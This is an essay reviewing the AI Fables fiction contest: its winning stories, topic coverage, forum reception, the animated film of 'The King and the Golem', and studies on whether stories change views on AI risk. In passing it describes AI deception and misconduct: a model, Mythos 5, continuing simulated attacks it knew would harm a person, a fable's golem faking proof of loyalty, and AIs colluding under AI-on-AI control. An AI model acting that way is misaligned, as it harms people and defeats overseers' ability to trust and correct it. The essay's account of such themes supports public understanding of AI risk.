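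Both objections resemble the complaint about genie stories, and they are fair criticisms of Bot's failure to understand people. Bot's excessive zeal has dated less, since Mythos 5 also continued attacks in the 2026 simulations that it acknowledged would harm a real person.

The first reader's other objections concerned what viewers would learn. Late in the draft, the story reveals that Bot's makers designed it to misbehave, as a "red-team" system for testing defences. A viewer could reasonably conclude that an AI would be safe as long as its makers tried to make it safe. The reader thought this was false, and that telling the public so mattered more than telling them anything else. The reader also noticed that Bot often chooses an elaborate scheme over an easy one. For example, it manipulates a man into bringing food when it could have used a delivery app. Elaborate schemes are funnier, but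 the usual warning about powerful optimisers is that they take the most direct route, whether or not people like it.

Another reader wanted more explanation, and suggested that someone give a short speech about AI's lack of human values while nuclear weapons destroy civilisation. The speech would make the lesson obvious, but it would also be the kind of moralizing that Sasi had asked writers to avoid.

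### The wider field

Sasi also called Ron Fein's *The Curious Incident Aboard the Calibrius* "amusing" and Arjun Singh's *Lir* "creepy". Several entries he did not mention went well beyond the idea of a master with a disobedient servant.

Louisa McDonald described "Simon Says" as a semi-satirical story about AI that imitates humans too well and the psychological power that language models might gain over people. It also has mental health and LGBTQ+ themes. In "Project Apep", Riley Harris imagined a world where alignment is hard but a series of well-publicised incidents has made developers extremely careful. Bob Jacobs's "The Black Knight's Gambit" is about using one AI to control another. The two AIs might cooperate in some way that no human has thought of, so people need something to watch the controlling AI, then something to watch that, and so on. dr_s recognised the idea as a "Godzilla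 strategy", named after the plan of sending one monster to fight another.

### Which ideas found a story?

The table matches the prize winners and honourable mentions to topics in the contest's call, based on the stories' plots and comments from the writers and judges.

| Topic in the call | Closest chosen story |
|---|---|
| Black boxes and interpretability | The rhyming fable; "Mirror, Mirror", according to the judges |
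| Alien ways of thinking | "The Tale of the Lion and the Boy", in part |
| Orthogonality | "Mirror, Mirror", according to dr_s |
| Instrumental convergence | "This is What Kills Us" |
| AI as an agent or a simulator of agents | None clearly |
| Outer misalignment | "This is What Kills Us" |
| Inner misalignment | None clearly |
| Deceptive alignment and the treacherous turn | "The King and the Golem" |
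| Recursive improvement and takeoff speed | The poem, in part; "This is What Kills Us" |
| Singletons and multipolar scenarios | None clearly |
| Arms races | None clearly |
| Rights for AI | None clearly |
| The psychology of existential risk | None clearly |

The chosen stories do best on the relationship between people and a single machine, and worst on relations among many machines or among the people who build them. Some of the gaps in coverage may reflect what people happened to send Sasi, who never promised to choose a story for every topic. A master and a servant are stock figures, so a writer can start the plot at once, while an arms race needs at least two rivals, each with a good reason to hurry. A fable could still depict one, with two kings each rushing to finish a golem before the other.

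The last gap is the most surprising, because Damon Sasi had added that heading himself. In the comment that inspired it, he had invited people with ideas for such stories to message him. "Project Apep" seems to come close to half of the heading, the part about social changes that might help people face a threat. Nothing in the descriptions of the chosen stories suggests a character who takes the danger seriously and still lives an ordinary life.

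Bard's wish for a fable of inner misalignment also went largely unmet. Such a story has to show that the master rewarded the right behaviour and that the servant still learned to want something else. The tale about a boy raised by a lion could do this well, but neither dr_s nor the judges described it in those terms. If Ngo's golem is disloyal, it must have acquired a goal its makers did not intend, but Ngo never says whether the golem is disloyal or how it would have acquired such a goal.

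The nearest match is the mother's well-behaved daughter in "The King and the Golem", who may have learned only to avoid punishment. Ngo could have settled whether the court spoiled her by adding a detail, such as a servant who saw her stealing on her first night in the palace, when she thought she was alone.

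## Did the stories reach readers beyond the forums?

About seven hours after Sasi announced the contest, an EA Forum user named Michel asked how the stories would find an audience. Michel worried that they would stay on effective altruist blogs, either because their style put other people off or because nobody made the effort to share them.

Jackson Wagner shared the worry. He had won a second prize in the Forum's Creative Writing Contest of 2021 for a piece of nonfiction, and had placed in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest. He wrote that even winning stories don't circulate much by default, and that the real benefit would come from one story going viral outside the community. He advised starting from something people already shared, such as a popular tweet about AI safety, or polishing an old favourite and turning it into audio or video. For that reason, he was spending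 most of his effective altruism time on the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Still, he thought $3,000 was not too much to pay for a chance at a hit.

The next day, Geoffrey Miller estimated that at least a few hundred people would watch a video he tweeted about, but probably fewer than ten would read a short story he tweeted about. He suggested treating the contest as a search for screenplay ideas.

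Sasi, replying as Daystar Eld, agreed that the risk was real. He hoped to gather enough good stories to promote through traditional publishing, audiobooks or animated videos. He and others had also discussed contacting people who had written older AI stories, so that an anthology could include their work alongside the new entries.

### What the forum scores show

Each post on the EA Forum has a karma score, which rises and falls with users' votes. The Forum's 2021 *Creative Writing Contest* is a comparable case because it also paid for stories and announced its results there. It was open to any subject related to effective altruism and advertised $22,000 in prizes. Most of the scores below come from the page that collects posts about that contest.

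| Post | 2021 contest | AI Fables contest |
|---|---|---|
| Call for entries | 149 karma, 65 comments | 76 karma, 52 comments |
| Announcement of winners | 124 karma, 12 comments | 39 karma, no comments |
| Winning story | 378 karma, 47 comments | 3 karma, for a comment linking to it |

The difference in the last row, 378 to 3, is the most striking but the least informative, because most of it reflects how the writers submitted their work. Forum users could read the 2021 winner, "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", as a post and vote on it. Ngo entered "The King and the Golem" by leaving a link in the comments, where few people would vote on anything.

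The first two rows compare similar posts and suggest that the AI Fables contest attracted less interest, especially once it was over. But the 2021 contest had a broader subject and much more prize money. *Creative Writing Contest* (Gertler, 2021) lists awards totaling $24,000, including a prize the judges added because of a tie. That is eight times what Sasi had promised. Many of the 52 comments under Sasi's call were entries or questions about deadlines, so the count overstates the amount of discussion.

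These scores can't be used to answer Michel's question, because only people with Forum accounts can give karma. Thousands of other readers could enjoy a story without affecting its score.

High karma didn't guarantee wider distribution either. By the time Aaron Gertler announced the 2021 winners, he had left the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, and it was up to his successor to make detailed plans for the stories. He expected the organisation to share the stories widely on social media. In the comments, one user promised up to $1,500 of their own money for good recordings, and another made a folder of excerpts for Instagram. Within four days, a third, David Reinstein, had read the winning story aloud for the EA Forum podcast.

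### The retreat, the anthology and the comic series

Participants in Sasi's September 2023 writing retreat wrote about 21 more short stories and scripts. When he announced the contest winners that November, he hoped that many of these would become public. He also planned an anthology of selected work from the retreat and other stories that had impressed the organisers. Three years later, the anthology does not seem to have come out. Some of the retreat's stories may have appeared separately, but there seems to be no public list of them.

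The plan to film "This is What Kills Us" as a comic series got further. On 26 October 2023, Rational Animations asked LessWrong users to criticise Wahls and Frost's screenplay. The channel offered $500 for feedback that led the writers to redo at least two episodes, $100 for changes that made the story more credible or entertaining, and $25 for smaller improvements.

One respondent asked whether the series was meant to inform the public or to convince decision-makers, whether it would ask viewers to do anything afterwards, and whether the channel's priority was accuracy or making something people would share. These questions extend Michel's worry, because a team can't judge whether a story has reached its audience until it has chosen one.

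The channel's main writer, who posts on LessWrong as Writer, announced a dozen other videos there between then and February 2025, but not this series. No finished version seems to have appeared since.

### The film of "The King and the Golem"

The contest's clearest success in reaching a wider audience is a film of its winning story, Rational Animations' *The King and the Golem*, released on YouTube on 8 November 2024. The film is almost a reading of Ngo's text with pictures. Writer explained in a LessWrong post, also titled *The King and the Golem* (2024), that the team removed some dialogue tags (phrases such as "said the king") and changed little else. Viewers therefore get the story without any added explanation of what the golem stands for.

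The film had a warm but quiet reception on the forums. Its LessWrong post reached 72 karma and drew one comment, from a reader who called both the story and the animation great. Its EA Forum post had 50 karma, the third-highest score among the 20 posts that Writer and colleagues made there between June 2023 and January 2025. It scored higher than the post announcing the contest's winners, which had 39 karma.

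The YouTube audience was probably far larger. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, an AI-written report from a company that sells such data, gave the channel 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million total views in August 2026. One recent video had 659,000 views, 2.7 times the median, so a typical recent video had about 244,000. The film may have done much better or worse, but even a tenth of 244,000 views would be more than 2,000 times the ten readers Miller expected for a short story.

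It is harder to say how many of those viewers were new to the subject. OutlierKit described the audience as young, mostly male and "deeply embedded" in the rationalist, AI safety and effective altruist communities. It inferred this from video titles and the other channels they watch, not from data about individual viewers. If the description is right, the film mostly reached people already close to the forums.

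Reaching people this way is expensive. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) reported that Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in the comparison combined. Divided by the channel's total views, that is about 13 cents a view, but the true figure is higher because the spending total is almost a year older than the view count. The contest's prize money paid for a script, but the film depended on a studio with its own donors.

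Abramovitch and Austin measured reach in viewer-minutes, which they calculated by multiplying a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watch. They assumed that share was a third unless a channel supplied its own figure. By that method, a 12-minute video with 244,000 views would produce about 976,000 viewer-minutes, or roughly 16,000 hours. They then multiplied each channel's total by three scores, for how influential its audience is, how well the message comes across and how far Abramovitch and Austin agree with it. Rational Animations came eighth in viewer-minutes per dollar, with or without these adjustments.

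The audience score is the most debatable part. Abramovitch and Austin gave Rational Animations a 4 and Robert Miles, who also makes videos about AI safety, a 12, partly because they had heard from three people who said they worked in the field because of his videos. Michaël Trazzi, another video maker, objected that a threefold gap was too large and that people name Miles because he was the first to make such videos and shows his face on screen.

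A more basic objection is that viewing time doesn't measure what anyone learned. In a comment on the comparison, Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or acted differently. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* calls viewer-minutes the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. This matters especially for fables because they are easy to misread. A viewer who thinks "The King and the Golem" is about a lonely king adds as many minutes to the total as one who sees why the golem's offer proves so little.

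A later contest asked for finished media instead of stories, which was close to Miller's advice. Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film "Writing Doom" won the $20,000 grand prize. It had 507,000 views when an EA Forum user estimated that it got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. The estimate assumes that the prize covered Shepherd's costs, which the user wasn't sure of.

### Ngo's book

Ngo has since published a collection of 22 stories with a commercial publisher, Encour Press, on 12 December 2025, according to NetGalley's *The Gentle Romance* (2025), a listing for reviewers. The blurb names three of the stories, and *The Gentle Romance Book Review*, by a reader who received a free copy, discusses several more, but neither mentions "The King and the Golem". The collection could still include the fable, since the reviewer says that Ngo had already published most of the stories online and that some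 are allegorical.

The book carries praise from the established science-fiction novelist Hannu Rajaniemi and from John Schulman, described in the blurb as the creator of ChatGPT. Their praise shows that Ngo's fiction has admirers beyond the forums, but not that the contest brought him any of them.

### Do such stories change what readers think?

The people who run these contests generally believe that fiction has already changed minds. The call for the 2021 contest, quoted in *Winners of the Creative Writing Contest*, described stories as a key part of effective altruism's growth. One of its examples was "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which apparently strongly influenced a prominent entrepreneur who later gave tens of millions of dollars to related causes. If so, a fable can have a large effect without reaching many people.

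Another example was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long novel by Yudkowsky. A commenter on Max Harms's essay *The unreasonable effectiveness of fiction* recalled a 2014 reunion of people who had attended workshops on reasoning. They were looking for questions that would split the group in half, and the first one that worked was whether they were there because of the novel. It is hard to generalise from this evidence because it leaves out everyone who read the book and lost interest. A novel read over several weeks may also affect people differently from a fable read in ten minutes.

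Controlled experiments can avoid the first problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes one that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues used ChatGPT to draft short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and the other giving statistics on the scale of the problem, which the researchers edited to match in length and tone. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, had each read one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

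Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose more when the story had an individual victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a difference of 0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.03. If the victim made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in only about 1.6% of such experiments (p = 0.016). The effect is probably real, but it looks small. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained their advantage. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than drawn from the news.

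The result offers only limited support for the AI Fables contest. Everyone in the study read about an AI risk, so some of the overall rise in concern may have come from being asked about it twice. The researchers measured concern soon after people finished reading, when it may not have faded. The study's stories described recognisable harms from AI, whereas Ngo's story leaves readers to make the connection to AI themselves.

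Above all, the study measured worry rather than the understanding Sasi wanted readers to gain. A commenter on the study similarly argued that concern is a reasonable measure only if people have also learned something true. The researchers noted that a story can be too vivid, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have been about nuclear power. A better test of Ngo's story, which nobody seems to have run, would give some people the fable and others a short essay on deceptive alignment, then ask both groups a week later why a machine's good behaviour might not prove that it is trustworthy.

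Two other experiments support the broader idea that stories can hold people's attention and make a remote problem feel closer. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) summarises one in which stories about AI engaged American state legislators as much as expert information did. Engaging legislators is a weaker result than persuading them, but the contest's organisers would have been glad to reach them.

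The other, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), concerned policy risks unrelated to AI. Participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. One trial, with 1,007 participants, dealt with science funding, and another, with 894, dealt with attacks on satellites. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's short scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, the gains were 0.80 and 0.90. The difference between these figures suggests that the expert's scenario alone added about 0.44 and 0.52, so reading a ready-made story helped too. But stories about the participants' own lives had the largest effect, and a tale about a king and a golem isn't personal in that way.

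### Stories written for AI models

Sasi and his entrants were trying to influence people, but some later projects have also tried to influence AI models. In 2025 and 2026, the Hyperstition project used AI to produce fiction, some of it intended to affect models that train on it. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself true. Language models learn from huge collections of text, so stories about treacherous machines might teach them that machines behave treacherously, and stories about trustworthy ones might do the opposite. If so, a fable that warns people could still be a bad influence on a model. "The King and the Golem", for example, explains how a disloyal servant might fake a proof of loyalty. A story written for training data doesn't need to appeal to human readers, as long as AI developers include it.
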